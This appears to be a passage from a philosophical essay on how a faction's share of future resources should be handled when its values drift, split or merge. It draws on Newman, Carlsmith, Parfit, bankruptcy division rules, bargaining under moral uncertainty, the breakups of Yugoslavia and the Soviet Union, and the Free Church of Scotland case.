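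*Power of assimilation* is the ability to absorb outside ideas without losing one's own. Newman thinks a state could adopt some of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's principles and remain essentially the same. The happiness party absorbed a theory of attention and then a population of engineered minds. Its defenders could call this a sign of vitality, but its critics could reply that the engineered minds absorbed the party. Newman offers no reliable way to tell which absorbed the other.

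*Logical sequence* favors K. Newman allows that a generation may not foresee where its reasoning will lead. He says minds develop "step by step" and the logic becomes visible afterwards. He believed Luther's creed had changed, through an orderly succession of views, into the unbelief of some later German thinkers, and he judged the result "a faithful development of the original idea". He was criticising Luther, but by the same reasoning a view can deny what its founders believed and still be a faithful development.

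The theologian J. B. Mozley doubted that logic could settle such disputes. In an 1847 review, *The Theory of Development*, he observed that every early Christian sect told the others to be logical. The Nestorians reasoned from Christ's two natures to two persons, while the Eutychians reasoned from his one person to one nature. Logic produces agreement only when people accept the same premises. An orderly series of changes may not even result from reasoning, because one step can help bring about another for political or psychological reasons without logically requiring it, as the legal scholar Eugene Volokh notes in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*.

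*Anticipation of its future* means that signs of the later doctrine appeared early. Most early monks did manual work, but St Pachomius, who wrote the first monastic rule, required a library in each of his houses. Newman takes this as a hint of the scholarship for which some monks later became famous. K's adherents would search the founders' letters for a remark that pleasure might be only the surface of something deeper. They would probably find one, but adherents of a rival successor could find a different remark. *On the Function of Heresy* objects to accounts of doctrine growing like an oak from an acorn, because people write them by looking back from the outcome.

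*Conservative action upon its past* counts most clearly against K. A true development adds to what came before and protects it, while a development that reverses what came before is corrupt. K's adherents are destroying the happy worlds that their founders wanted to create. If they had left those worlds alone and used only empty galaxies for K, they would have a much better case for being the same party. A judge could apply this note by looking at how a successor treats the founders' projects, even if she could not understand the successor's values.

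According to Church Life Journal's *John Henry Newman and the Possibility of Doctrinal Corruption*, the theologian David Bentley Hart objects that Newman looked only to the past, whereas Christianity also looks toward a future that could justify radical breaks in doctrine. K's adherents could defend themselves in the same way, by saying that the founders cared about the best future but didn't know what it was.

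The last note, *chronic vigour*, is continued activity over a long time. Newman thought that corruption soon ends in collapse, so an idea that stays active is probably sound. K might pass this test after 10,000 years, but a judge who has to decide now can't wait for the result. Guaranteed resources would also make survival weaker evidence. Newman says that lifeless opinions can last through habit or dependence on political institutions, and a party that owned galaxies could keep such an opinion going almost indefinitely.

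So K fails on principles and on its treatment of the past, does well on logical sequence, and could eventually pass on vigour. The other three notes can be argued either way. Newman gives no rule for weighing the notes when they conflict, so two honest judges could reach opposite decisions.

Mozley's main objection is that Newman defines corruption as the loss of a type and so overlooks exaggeration. Courage can become rashness, and generosity can become extravagance, without losing the quality that made it admirable. A plain exaggeration could therefore pass all seven of Newman's notes. For example, another branch of the happiness party might fill its galaxies with tiny brains that feel one simple pleasure forever. This branch would keep the founders' doctrine, and its reasoning might be orderly, but the founders might be as horrified by the result as by K.

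### What the party would have become

A judge could ask what the party would have become under good conditions, such as full information and freedom from pressure, instead of comparing a successor with its founders. This test is appealing because people can be wrong about what they care about. Someone might support a cause only because she wants to impress a friend, and drop it once she understood her motive. The test would be based on her idealised values, meaning what she would value without that mistake.

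The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has some sympathy for idealisation, but he describes a case that makes idealisation hard to trust. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" shows him an ideal world in which light bounces among tiny mirror-like machines in complex patterns. Galaxy Joe can't explain why this world is good. He says it is a bit like happiness, compares it to abstract jazz, and admits that it probably isn't conscious in any ordinary sense, but he insists that it would be a terrible mistake to create a world of happy puppies instead. Carlsmith would agree with him after going through the same process. For now, he can't tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or gone badly wrong, and he wonders whether there is any answer. The happiness party's founders would be in the same position if they could meet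 the adherents of K.

One of Carlsmith's objections is that idealisation is indeterminate. People could acquire the same information in different orders and end up with different values, much as a chance meeting with someone who loves the Stoics can change someone's life. Suppose a novel that contains no falsehoods regularly turns altruists into egoists. Its readers say it opened their eyes, while altruists who haven't read it call it brainwashing. It isn't clear whether an ideal process would include reading the book. Two successors might each show that a reasonable process led from the founders to them, and we could not use the test to choose between them.

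Letting the party choose its own process of reflection leads to circularity. If its members choose by their present attitudes, they may disagree or choose badly. Some would pick a process that fixed their beliefs early and kept them ignorant. If they choose by their idealised attitudes, someone must first decide how to idealise those attitudes. Carlsmith compares this to choosing the best voting procedure by holding a vote under the best voting procedure. Choosing a process that people endorse after going through it is no safer, because brainwashing could make people grateful for having been brainwashed. More checking doesn't solve the problem either, because it is hard to say why ten copies of a person should think about each step for a thousand years rather than a hundred copies for a billion.

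Carlsmith also thinks that idealisation can make people too passive. They treat their values as something to discover, when they partly have to decide what to value. A friend of his worried that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self. Similarly, if a judge told the happiness party's living members that they would have come to value K under good conditions, they could reply that they had considered K and didn't want it. It would be strange to take away their share because of a prediction about what they would have chosen under those conditions.

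One reply is that different processes might lead to the same values after enough reflection, though Moorhouse and MacAskill give reasons to doubt this. Another is that some vagueness may be tolerable, just as people can identify a bald man without knowing how many hairs make the difference. Carlsmith points out that few of his possible idealised selves would want to eat as many bricks as they could. A judge could therefore reject a successor whose values no reasonable process would have produced, even if she couldn't choose among the others. This would help against crude brainwashing but would probably not settle the case of K.

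A more modest idealisation might be easier to apply. Carlsmith sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself that can visit any place or time but isn't much smarter than he is and can't redesign its own mind. He trusts its advice more because he can understand it, and trusts it less as he imagines it becoming more alien. A judge could ask what the founders would have thought if they had more facts and time but still had ordinary minds. They could not have come to value K, because they could not have understood it. This test would give a definite answer about K, but it would also prevent the party from learning anything that a human mind couldn't understand.

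### When every step passes but the result fails

The happiness party reached K through many changes, each of which might have seemed reasonable at the time. Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* illustrates the danger by imagining that Gandhi is offered a million dollars for each pill he takes that makes him 1 percent more willing to commit murder. Suppose he is always comfortable with becoming 5 percent more murderous than he currently is, but no more. The original Gandhi agrees to become 95 percent as peaceful as he was. The 95 percent Gandhi then agrees to go down to 90 percent, and eventually he is killing people in the streets, which the original Gandhi would never have agreed to.

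A party can also lose most of its original commitments through a series of small changes. Suppose each generation keeps 95 percent of the founders' commitments that the previous generation still held. A judge who requires each generation to keep at least 90 percent will approve every step, but only 49 percent of the original commitments remain after 14 generations, and only 10 percent after 45. Parfit's psychological continuity permits the same gradual loss.

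One solution is to compare each generation with the founders. If the party must keep at least half of the founders' commitments, it loses its claim at the fourteenth generation. Mozley gives a good reason to judge this way. Newman had described the Church's tradition as a "chain of indefinitely many links", each supported by those before it, and had asked when corruption could have entered. Mozley answered that a man whose generosity has grown into extravagance could ask the same question. We can see that he has gone too far without knowing when it happened.

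Measuring change from the start can be harsh. The fourteenth generation in the example changed no more than the thirteenth, but only the fourteenth loses the share. As under the doctrine rule, members who knew they were close to losing the share would have a reason to stop thinking. Over a long enough period, even a party that only corrected its mistakes might change too much to keep its share. A percentage would also be hard to calculate, since values have no units.

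Alexander suggests that Gandhi set a fence, a point on the slope that he commits in advance not to pass. A fence works best at a point that stands out, so that he isn't tempted to keep moving it. The happiness party's founders could have required that anything their successors valued involve somebody feeling something. This would have allowed the successors to include animals and artificial minds but not to adopt K. But the founders would have had to know which part of their view mattered most to them, and they might have been wrong.

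Measuring step by step avoids an arbitrary cut-off and lets a party learn far more than its founders knew. It can also expose a sudden change, such as a takeover. But it permits the gradual slide to K, and the result depends on how the judge divides the history. Ten changes of 5 percent would each pass a test that a single change of 40 percent would fail, though both routes leave the party with about 60 percent of its original commitments. A rival could therefore transform a party slowly without losing the benefit of the party's share.

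The remaining remedy is to require each stage to endorse the next. Its main advantage is that people with the earlier values have a say. They must approve the change before it happens, because people whose values have already changed will usually approve of the result. But this requirement does not stop a slide by itself, since each Gandhi endorses the next one. The slide stops only if Gandhi at some stage looks further ahead and refuses to begin.

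People may also be unable to judge a change in advance. Ammann cites the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that experiences such as becoming a parent can transform a person in ways she can't foresee. The philosopher Agnes Callard argues that a person can still rationally work toward a value she only partly grasps, which Callard calls aspiration, as when she tries to learn to appreciate fine cooking. One stage could therefore endorse a successor that it partly understands, but the founders of the happiness party could not have endorsed K in any informed way.

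The fixes seem to work best together. Endorsement in advance protects members from imposed changes, and an occasional comparison with the founders can reveal a long drift that every generation approved. Using both would still disqualify some parties whose values had changed a great deal through honest reflection. Founders who dislike that result have to accept the risk of supporting something like K.

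### The incentive to change a rival's values

If people take their shares with them when they change views, changing people's minds becomes a way to acquire resources. Suppose that A, with its 50 points, spends 4 of them on a campaign that converts a third of B's members. The converts bring 10 of B's 30 points with them, so A ends up with 56. If B also spent 4 points on an equally effective campaign against A, it would take nearly 17 points, because A has more to take. The largest party would therefore be the most attractive target. If both campaigns failed, the parties would have wasted 8 points on the sort of contest that the division was meant to prevent.

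Under the descent rule, A gains nothing by recruiting individual converts, but it would gain the use of all 30 points if it could steer B's development until B's successors wanted what A wants. Only the doctrine rule removes most of the incentive to change B's values.

A test of the content of people's beliefs can't deter brainwashing without also punishing honest reflection. Someone who joined A after honest study and someone whom A brainwashed may believe exactly the same things, so the test has to let both keep their shares, which rewards brainwashing, or let neither keep them. To distinguish the two, a judge has to know how each came to hold those beliefs.

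A test of cause deters manipulation if A can expect to lose points by running the campaign. Suppose that whenever a judge detects A's manipulation, the 10 points go back to serving B's view. A's expected gain is 10(1 − p) − 4, where p is the probability of detection, so A expects to lose only if p is above 60 percent. If A also loses another 10 points when caught, p only has to be above 30 percent. These figures are invented, but they suggest that penalties could make up for a judge's limited ability to detect manipulation.

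The judge would still need to distinguish manipulation from persuasion. The next essay in Ammann's series contrasts two people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening attentively, free to stop at any time. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological coercion to make its members love jazz. The essay proposes that the difference is how far people direct the change and can slow, stop or reverse it. Finley, who becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommendation algorithm supplies a stream of videos, falls in between. Many campaigns to convert a rival's members would probably look more like Finley's case than Elsa's.

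Another possible sign of manipulation is that the method would have worked equally well for any conclusion. Carlsmith finds this test helpful but incomplete. People would have loved a different home town if they had grown up there, and nobody calls that manipulation. Some harmful messages might also work only because of their specific content, so a judge using this test would miss them.

People who have been successfully manipulated sincerely hold their new values. If the judge returns their share to B's view, they lose control of it because of something A did to them, but if they keep control, A gets what it wanted. The judge can protect the converts' present wishes and also remove A's reward only by making A replace B's lost points from its own share. The converts could then keep their 10 points, A could give 10 to B, and A would gain nothing from the campaign.

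A strict test could also help leaders who want to stop their members from changing. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of values nor prevent legitimate ones, and the second requirement seems just as important for parties. B's leaders might call every argument from A manipulation and forbid their members to hear it. They would then keep all 30 points, even if a third of the members would have joined A after hearing the arguments and considering them freely.

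## Dividing and combining shares when parties split or merge

More than one successor can pass a test for being the same party. Suppose B's adherents argue for a century and end up in two camps of equal size. Both camps reached their views by honest reflection and kept about the same amount of what the founders believed. Each claims to be B and to be entitled to B's 30 points.

### One party with two successors

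Parfit considered what happens when one person has two successors. In his example, a man's body is dying, and the brains of his two identical brothers no longer work. Surgeons transplant half of the man's brain into each brother's body. Both people who wake up remember the man's life, have his character and intend to finish what he started.

The man can't be identical to both of them, because they would then be identical to each other, and they are two people who could live in different countries and disagree about everything. Neither is a better candidate than the other, so Parfit concludes that the man is neither. Yet if only one transplant had worked, we would say that he had survived. His relation to that person is the same whether or not the other transplant works, and a second success can hardly be as bad for him as death. Parfit concludes that what matters in survival can hold between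 one person and two later people, although identity can't.

If an agreement gave B's share only to whoever is identical to B, both camps would get nothing, although either would have kept all 30 points if the other had never formed. Each camp would then gain 30 points if its rival disappeared, which is a dangerous incentive in an agreement meant to prevent fighting. The agreement can avoid this because a share, unlike identity, can be divided. But as Steuwer argues, what people have reason to care about doesn't determine what they are entitled to. Parfit's case therefore removes one reason for giving the camps nothing, but the drafters must still decide how much each should get.

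Most splits would be less even. Suppose 80 percent of B's adherents adopt a revised view (B1), 15 percent adopt a more radical one (B2), and 5 percent keep the original doctrine (B0). Suppose also that a judge can say how many of the founders' commitments each branch has kept. The table shows three ways to divide B's 30 points.

| Branch | Share of adherents | Commitments kept | Points, equal by branch | Points, by adherents | Points, by closeness |
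|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 80% | 60% | 10 | 24 | 9 |
| B2 | 15% | 40% | 10 | 4.5 | 6 |
| B0 | 5% | 100% | 10 | 1.5 | 15 |

Dividing equally by branch encourages people to create branches. B1's leaders could announce that they were really two denominations, separated by some point of ritual. Each of the four branches would then get 7.5 points, so B1's adherents would have 15 points instead of 10. People sometimes divide resources by counting labels. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, mentions investors who spread their savings evenly over whatever funds they are offered. Investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their savings into bonds, while otherwise similar investors offered one bond fund and four stock funds often put only a fifth into bonds.

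Dividing by adherents solves this problem, since B1's two denominations would still have only 24 points between them. But a branch could then gain points by having more children or recruiting people with no connection to B. Counting only those who belonged to B on a fixed date would prevent this, but it would ignore everyone born later. The people who kept the original doctrine might also resent getting 1.5 points because other members had changed their minds.

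Dividing shares by closeness to the original values favours the people whose values changed least, so it rewards a branch for refusing to reflect. It also requires a unit for measuring values, which nobody has. It also fails to discourage artificial splits. If B0's members formed two identical sects, each would score 100 percent for closeness, and together they would get 20 points instead of 15.

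Multiplying closeness by the number of adherents would remove that last problem. B1 would get about 24.4 points, B2 3.1 and B0 2.5. If B0 split into two identical sects, they would still have 2.5 points between them, because the weights of the parts add up to the weight of the whole.

### Splitting and merging claims

Economists have studied this kind of manipulation in claims problems, where the amount available is too small to meet all the claims. Schlegel (2026), in *Bi-Compositional Division Rules*, gives the example of creditors dividing what is left of an insolvent firm. Let the claims be c₁, c₂ and so on, with a total of C, and let E be the amount available. A division rule gives each claimant an amount between zero and her full claim, and the awards add up to E.

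Under the proportional rule, everyone gets the same fraction of her claim, so a claimant with claim c gets cE/C. Under constrained equal awards, everyone gets the same amount, a, unless her claim is smaller, in which case she gets her whole claim. Under constrained equal losses, everyone gets her claim minus the same amount, b, or nothing if her claim is smaller than b. The values of a and b are whatever makes the awards add up to E.

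Suppose two parties each claim 2 units and there are only 2 units to divide. All three rules give each party 1 unit. One party then splits into two branches that claim 1 unit each.

| Rule | Awards for claims of 2 and 2 | Awards for claims of 1, 1 and 2 | Total for the two branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 1 |
| Constrained equal awards | 1, 1 | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 4/3 |
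| Constrained equal losses | 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 4/3 | 2/3 |

Under equal awards, the party gains a third of a unit by splitting, because it then receives two equal portions instead of one. Under equal losses, it loses a third of a unit by splitting, because each branch bears a full portion of the loss. Two small parties would therefore want to merge under equal losses, since merging would raise their total from 2/3 to 1. Under the proportional rule, the total is 1 whether they are split or merged.

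Several theorems single out the proportional rule for this reason, under different conditions. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) describes the original result, which Barry O'Neill proved in 1982. O'Neill required that claimants could not change their total award by pooling several claims or by dividing one among new, possibly fictitious, claimants. He also required that a rule treat equal claims equally, respond to small changes without sudden jumps, distribute the whole amount, and ignore anyone whose claim is zero. Only the proportional rule meets all these conditions. In 1999 M. Angeles de Frutos considered merging and splitting separately, because a rule may prevent people from gaining by one but not by the other.

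Schlegel reaches the same rule from different conditions. Any two claimants must divide their combined award as they would if nobody else were involved. If the amount available turns out smaller than expected, treating the original awards as claims and dividing again must give the same result as dividing the smaller amount directly. If it turns out larger, keeping the original awards and dividing the extra among the unmet parts of the claims must give the same result as starting over. These conditions would suit a division of the future, since the parties can't know in advance how many galaxies anyone will be able to reach.

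Among rules that meet these conditions for at least three potential claimants, only the proportional rule rewards neither merging nor splitting. The rules that meet these conditions and also treat equal claims equally form a continuous family, with equal awards at one end, equal losses at the other and proportional division in between. Each rule has a parameter θ. When θ is finite and not zero, a claimant with claim c receives the award x for which e^(θx) − 1 = λ(e^(θc) − 1), where λ is a fraction that is the same for every claimant. When θ is zero, the rule is proportional division.

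Even mild departures from proportional division create an incentive to merge or split. In the example with claims of 1, 1 and 2, setting θ to 1 gives the two branches about 0.88 units between them, so they would gain by merging. Setting θ to −1 gives them about 1.12, so a party that claimed 2 would gain by splitting.

These results concern parties that differ only in the size of their claims. Schlegel and Mamageishvili (2026), in *Path-Independent Deleveraging Rules*, consider a futures exchange that has to cut back profitable positions because traders on the other side can't pay. Each account has a position, which works like a claim, and equity, the value of what the trader owns in the account. The proportional rule is again the only one in their class that rewards neither splitting nor merging. But under the other rules, the effect of splitting depends on what a trader has to divide. If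 a version of equal awards limits each account in proportion to its equity, splitting an account also splits its equity, so each new account has a lower limit and the trader gains nothing.

Numbers of adherents could serve the same purpose in a division of the future. In the earlier example, suppose each branch has one million adherents and the other party has two million. If the limit on each award is proportional to membership, each branch gets half a unit and the other party gets one unit, so a party gains nothing by splitting.

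Merging might still increase the parties' combined award. Suppose one party has three million adherents but claims only 1 unit, a second has one million and claims 3, and a third has four million and claims 4. With 4 units to divide, the first two get 1 and 0.6. If they merge, their combined award rises from 1.6 to 2, because the first party's large membership now counts toward the second party's large claim.

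### Where the original claims come from

None of these theorems determines what anyone's claim should be. Suppose one of B's camps claims all 30 points because it has the old institutions and most of the members, and a smaller camp claims 10 because it has a third of the members. The proportional rule gives the larger camp 22.5 points and the smaller camp 7.5, equal awards gives them 20 and 10, and equal losses gives them 25 and 5. If the larger camp's claim to everything was unjustified, all of these results are wrong.

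The proportional rule also keeps a party from gaining by splitting only when the branches' claims add up to the original claim. Suppose B splits into two camps and each claims the full 30 points as the true B. If A claims 50 and C claims 20, the claims now total 130. Dividing 100 points proportionally gives each of B's camps about 23, or 46 together, up from 30. A falls to about 38 and C to about 15, though neither has done anything. The obvious remedy is to fix B's total at 30 and let the camps divide only that. A and C would then have no stake in how the camps divide it, unless the camps meant to use their shares very differently.

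Claimants who know that larger claims bring larger awards have a reason to exaggerate. Zumer and colleagues note that nearly all research on claims problems takes the claims as given, and they study what happens when people have to pay to support them. Proving a true claim requires spending on evidence and lawyers, and a false claim costs at least as much because of penalties. Under the proportional rule, an extra unit of claim can raise the award by almost a whole unit in some cases and by almost nothing in others, so no ordinary level of costs always both deters lying and makes honest proof worthwhile. Honesty is the best choice in every case only if each unit of false claim costs at least a full unit and proving a true claim is free.

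A rule based on a division recorded in the Talmud is better at discouraging exaggerated claims. With two claimants, each does best by claiming honestly whenever a unit of true claim takes at most half a unit of resources to prove and a unit of false claim takes at least half. But the rule can reward splitting. If two parties each claim 2 units and there is 1 unit to divide, each receives 1/2. If one of them splits into two parties claiming 1 unit each, all three receive 1/3, so the split raises that party's total from 1/2 to 2/3. Drafters who want protection against artificial splits may therefore have to accept more exaggeration or put more resources into checking claims.

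A merger can create a dispute even if the total share never changes. Suppose A, with 50 points, unites with C, with 20, and a century later their descendants separate into two groups of equal size. An equal division would give each group 35 points, which would be reasonable if both groups had formed within the merged party. But if they were still recognisably A and C, A's people would have lost 15 points by uniting and parting again. Some members may also refuse to merge and claim their party's whole share, as a small minority did when two Scottish churches united in 1900.

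### Why merging can weaken a bargainer

The rules above apply to claims that already exist. Merging has a different effect when parties are still negotiating over the shares. Suppose three parties of equal strength must agree on how to divide one unit, and none of them gets anything without an agreement. Nash bargaining, which maximises the product of their gains, gives each party 1/3. If two of them negotiate as one party, there are only two bargainers, so the pair's combined share falls from 2/3 to 1/2, or 1/4 for each member.

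This is the joint-bargaining paradox, which the economist John Harsanyi identified. It is surprising because people usually unite to gain strength. One explanation is that each party can block the agreement by refusing to sign, so two parties that merge give up one of their two vetoes. Chae and Heidhues (2001), in *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox*, treat a coalition as a single player whose preferences combine those of its members. They find that uniting doesn't benefit the members in pure bargaining, where nobody can gain anything unless everyone agrees, but can benefit them in other situations.

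For example, two of the three parties might be able to seize 80 percent of the resources if they acted together. If they negotiate as one party with that as their fallback, only the remaining 20 percent is open to bargaining. They get half of it, so they end up with 90 percent, or 45 percent each. If all three had negotiated separately with no fallback, each would have got a third of the resources.

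The paradox suggests that movements would have reason to split before negotiating. If A and B were the only parties, each would get half. If A's adherents came as two denominations, and everyone accepted them as separate parties, together they would get two-thirds. B would then want to split too, and the number of parties might keep growing until the talks became unmanageable. Giving the parties different weights could prevent this.

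### Counting moral theories

Philosophers have met the same problem in work on moral uncertainty, which asks how someone should act when she has some confidence, or credence, in several moral theories. One proposal is that she should follow the theory she finds most likely. Lloyd describes a person who has 1 percent credence in each of 98 theories that all recommend the same action, and 2 percent in another theory that ranks that action worst. Under this proposal, she should follow the 2 percent theory, although she is 98 percent sure it's wrong. If she counts the 98 theories as versions of one theory, she should instead take the action they recommend.

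Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, agree that the way someone counts theories shouldn't affect what she ought to do. They examine an approach in which the theories bargain with one another, with a weight for each theory equal to the person's credence in it. The solution is the option with the largest value of

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × …

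Here u is the value a theory assigns to the option, d is the value it assigns to the outcome without agreement, and p is the person's credence in the theory. Suppose she replaces a theory that has 30 percent credence with two identical copies that have 15 percent each. For any given option, both copies assign the same gain, x, and x^0.15 × x^0.15 is x^0.3, so counting one theory twice doesn't change the result.

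Weights of this kind also remove the joint-bargaining paradox. If three parties each have a weight of 1/3 and two of them merge, the merged party has a weight of 2/3 and gets 2/3 of the resources. But weights, like claims, need a basis. For one uncertain person, they are based on that person's credences. For a division of the future, they might be based on how many adherents each party has or how much power it has when the parties sign the agreement.

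The result about copies doesn't cover every split, since real branches want different things. It extends easily to parties that each want as much as possible for themselves, value every unit equally and get nothing without agreement. If A, B and C are such parties with weights of 50, 30 and 20, they get 50, 30 and 20 percent. If B then divides into two branches with weights of 15 each, A and C still get 50 and 20 percent.

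Attitudes to risk can change this. Lloyd considers a risk-averse theory with 60 percent credence and one that isn't risk-averse with 40 percent. If the outcome without agreement is a lottery weighted by credence, weighted bargaining gives the first theory only about half the money, because a risk-averse party will accept less to avoid the chance of getting nothing. A branch that became more risk-averse than its parent could therefore lose resources in a new round of bargaining, even if its weight was right.

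If each theory's share matches the person's credence in it, as Lloyd proposes, splitting a theory doesn't change the total share that its parts start with. The theories can then trade. Lloyd tentatively proposes a rule for setting the terms, which considers only outcomes that waste nothing and leave no theory worse off than it would be without a deal. A theory's satisfaction with an outcome is the fraction of these outcomes that it considers no better. The rule picks the outcome that makes the least satisfied theory as satisfied as possible. An exact copy of a theory would be as satisfied as the original, so adding one should make no difference.

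*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) also starts by giving each moral theory a share in proportion to credence. In one of its cases, Jane divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and anti-natalism, which opposes creating anyone. If each theory's half of her money goes to what that theory favours, one half pays for fertility treatment and the other for contraception, and the effects cancel out. Spending everything on preventing malaria is better according to both theories, so they agree to that.

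To choose among possible deals, Kaczmarek and colleagues use the version of Nash bargaining that gives every theory equal weight. They consider the difference from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's weighted version unimportant for their purposes, but it would matter if someone subdivided a theory. Suppose two theories can gain 6 units by cooperating and can divide the gain as they like, so each gets 3. If one theory appears as two identical copies, the method maximises x² × (6 − x), where x is the gain to the duplicated theory. This is largest at x = 4, so the duplicated theory gets 4 units and the other gets 2. Even if a division fixed the shares proportionally, it could therefore still reward artificial splits whenever the parties traded.

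The outcome depends on the number of negotiations as well as the number of parties. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. One of her moral theories gives much more weight to the donation, and the other gives much more weight to the killing. If the theories bargain over each decision separately, the result is a coin toss for each. If they bargain over both together, Jenny makes each decision according to the theory that gives it more weight.

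The same thing would happen in Nardo's model of near and distant resources. If two equal parties negotiated over the two kinds separately, they would split each evenly. They would reach the much better division by distance only if they negotiated over both kinds together. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that a person should consider together whatever she can decide together, which would favour a single negotiation here.

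Lloyd also considers what should happen when credences change. In one case, a person has equal credence in two theories and will receive 100 units of money now and 100 later. The most valuable purpose is available only now according to the first theory, and only later according to the second. If the second theory's share of the money now is traded for the first theory's share later, the outcome is worth 1,100 by each theory's standards, compared with 750 without the trade.

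But the person might lose confidence in one of the theories before the later payment. Lloyd thinks that theory should then lose much of its claim under the deal, because "the dead hand" of past credences shouldn't govern what a person does now. Lloyd decides what is appropriate at any time by asking what deals the theories would have made if the person had always had her present credences.

The nearest equivalent in a division of the future would be to recalculate every share, including those set by past deals, whenever a view gained or lost adherents. C's adherents would welcome this if they had won over most of the population. But a party that had given up nearby resources in exchange for distant ones might lose part of its claim before it collected anything. Its members would then have a complaint, which is not a problem for Lloyd's theories because a theory cannot be wronged.

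### Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union

States have had to divide what they once held in common. In 1991 and 1992 Yugoslavia broke up into Slovenia, Croatia, Macedonia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia (Serbia and Montenegro). The Federal Republic claimed to be the old state, which the others had left. The others replied that the old state no longer existed and that all five were its successors. In 1992 the United Nations refused to let the Federal Republic take over Yugoslavia's membership automatically. The Federal Republic dropped its claim after Slobodan Milošević lost power in 2000 and joined the United Nations as a new member.

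In June 2001 the five states signed an agreement on the old state's property and debts. The table compares their shares of its foreign financial assets with equal shares and with shares proportional to population, using rounded figures from the 1991 census.

| Successor | Equal division | By population | Agreed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Republic of Yugoslavia | 20% | 44% | 38% |
| Croatia | 20% | 20% | 23% |
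| Slovenia | 20% | 8% | 16% |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 20% | 19% | 15.5% |
| Macedonia | 20% | 9% | 7.5% |

Slovenia was the richest republic, and its share of the assets was about twice its share of the population. This suggests that economic weight counted as well as population. The states also used different percentages for different kinds of property. Croatia received 28.49 percent of the gold and other reserves at the Bank for International Settlements, and the Federal Republic received 36.52 percent. Land and buildings generally went to the state where they stood. Each kind of property had its own natural basis for division, and the successors did not need to agree on a single measure of who had the best claim to be Yugoslavia.

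Unlike the Federal Republic, Russia was able to take over its predecessor's membership of the United Nations, including the permanent seat and veto on the Security Council. When the Soviet Union ended in December 1991, most of the other former republics supported this, and no member state objected. Earlier that month, an agreement had assigned Russia 61.34 percent of the Soviet Union's foreign debts and assets, and Ukraine 16.37 percent. Russia later offered to take on all the debt if the other republics gave up their claims to the assets. Most accepted, but Ukraine never ratified its agreement.

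The clearest difference between Russia and the Federal Republic is that the other successors accepted Russia's claim and rejected the Federal Republic's. Size alone can't explain why Russia succeeded, since it had about half of the Soviet population and the Federal Republic had 44 percent of Yugoslavia's. Other governments also had practical reasons to want one state to be responsible for Soviet debts and nuclear weapons. If parties to a division of the future behaved in the same way, a branch might keep the original party's position because the others found that convenient, whether or not it would pass a philosophical test.

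The Security Council seat was also indivisible. For indivisible resources, Lloyd proposes a lottery in which each theory's chance of winning matches the person's credence in it. With many such items, separate lotteries will usually bring the overall result close to the intended proportions. A party's successors could do the same, with chances based on their shares. But a single draw for something as valuable as a veto would leave most of them with nothing, so they might prefer to give it to one branch and compensate the others, much as Russia took on the other republics' debts.

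### When every party reaches the same view

Suppose A, B and C go on reflecting until all their members hold the same view, D. Under the holder rule, all 100 points then serve D whoever holds them, so nobody could improve the outcome by winning a dispute about a split or merger. The descent rule gives the same result if D developed out of all three views by approved steps. Under the doctrine rule, trustees would go on serving three doctrines that nobody believed, and the division alone would prevent everyone from getting what they wanted.

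People can accept the same theory and still want different things. If everyone became an egoist like the one Tomasik describes, they would all agree that people should look after themselves, but each would want the resources for her own immortal copy. Views on which people should favour their own family or nation have the same effect. The division stops mattering only if the shared view ranks outcomes the same way for everyone.

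Nearly complete convergence could strain the agreement more than wide disagreement would. If A and B come to hold D and C doesn't, 80 points serve D and 20 serve C's view. The adherents of D no longer need protection from each other, so the agreement now only denies them a fifth of all resources. C's members depend on the agreement more than ever, because no third party is left to side with them.

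## Choosing who decides whether a party is the same

If almost everyone came to hold D, C's members would need someone other than D's adherents to decide whether they still had a right to their 20 points. Most possible judges would either gain from the result or know little about the view they were judging. Courts have faced this problem in church property disputes, where donors give a church money for the sake of a faith, the church divides, and each side says it is the church the donors meant. Applying these cases to a division of the future is an inference.

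### The Free Church of Scotland

In 1843 some 470 ministers left the Church of Scotland, the country's official church, because they thought the state was interfering in its spiritual affairs. They gave up their churches, houses and incomes and founded the Free Church of Scotland. They still believed the state had a duty to support the true church, a belief known as the Establishment Principle. Thomas Chalmers, who chaired the Free Church's first General Assembly, said they were leaving a corrupt establishment but would gladly return to a pure one. The Free Church circulated his address to potential donors.

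Later in the century, most of the Free Church's leaders wanted to unite with the United Presbyterian Church, which opposed any state support for religion. The two churches also differed over predestination, the doctrine that God has already chosen who will be saved. Cranmer's *Christian Doctrine and Judicial Review* describes how they accommodated each other's views. In 1892 the Free Church passed an act denying that God condemns people regardless of their own sin. It also allowed ministers to disagree about anything outside "the substance of the Reformed Faith", and the church kept the power to decide what that substance was.

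The union took place in 1900, after the General Assembly approved it by 643 votes to 27, according to The Spectator's *The Decision Against the United Free Church of Scotland* (1904). The United Presbyterians brought in about 200,000 communicants, according to *Religious Litigation*, a 1904 newspaper report. The new body called itself the United Free Church. The few who had voted against the union decided to continue as the Free Church, but when they arrived at the Assembly Hall the next day, they found the gates locked and two policemen on guard.

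That December the minority sued for all the property the Free Church had held before the union. They argued that donors had given it in trust for particular doctrines, which the United Free Church no longer held. The Scottish courts ruled against them. One appeal judge was willing to assume that the Establishment Principle had been essential in 1843, but he thought the church had the power to abandon it. According to a summary of the 1902 decision, *Bannatyne v Overtoun*, the court also rejected dividing the assets between the claimants, which meant that one side would get everything.

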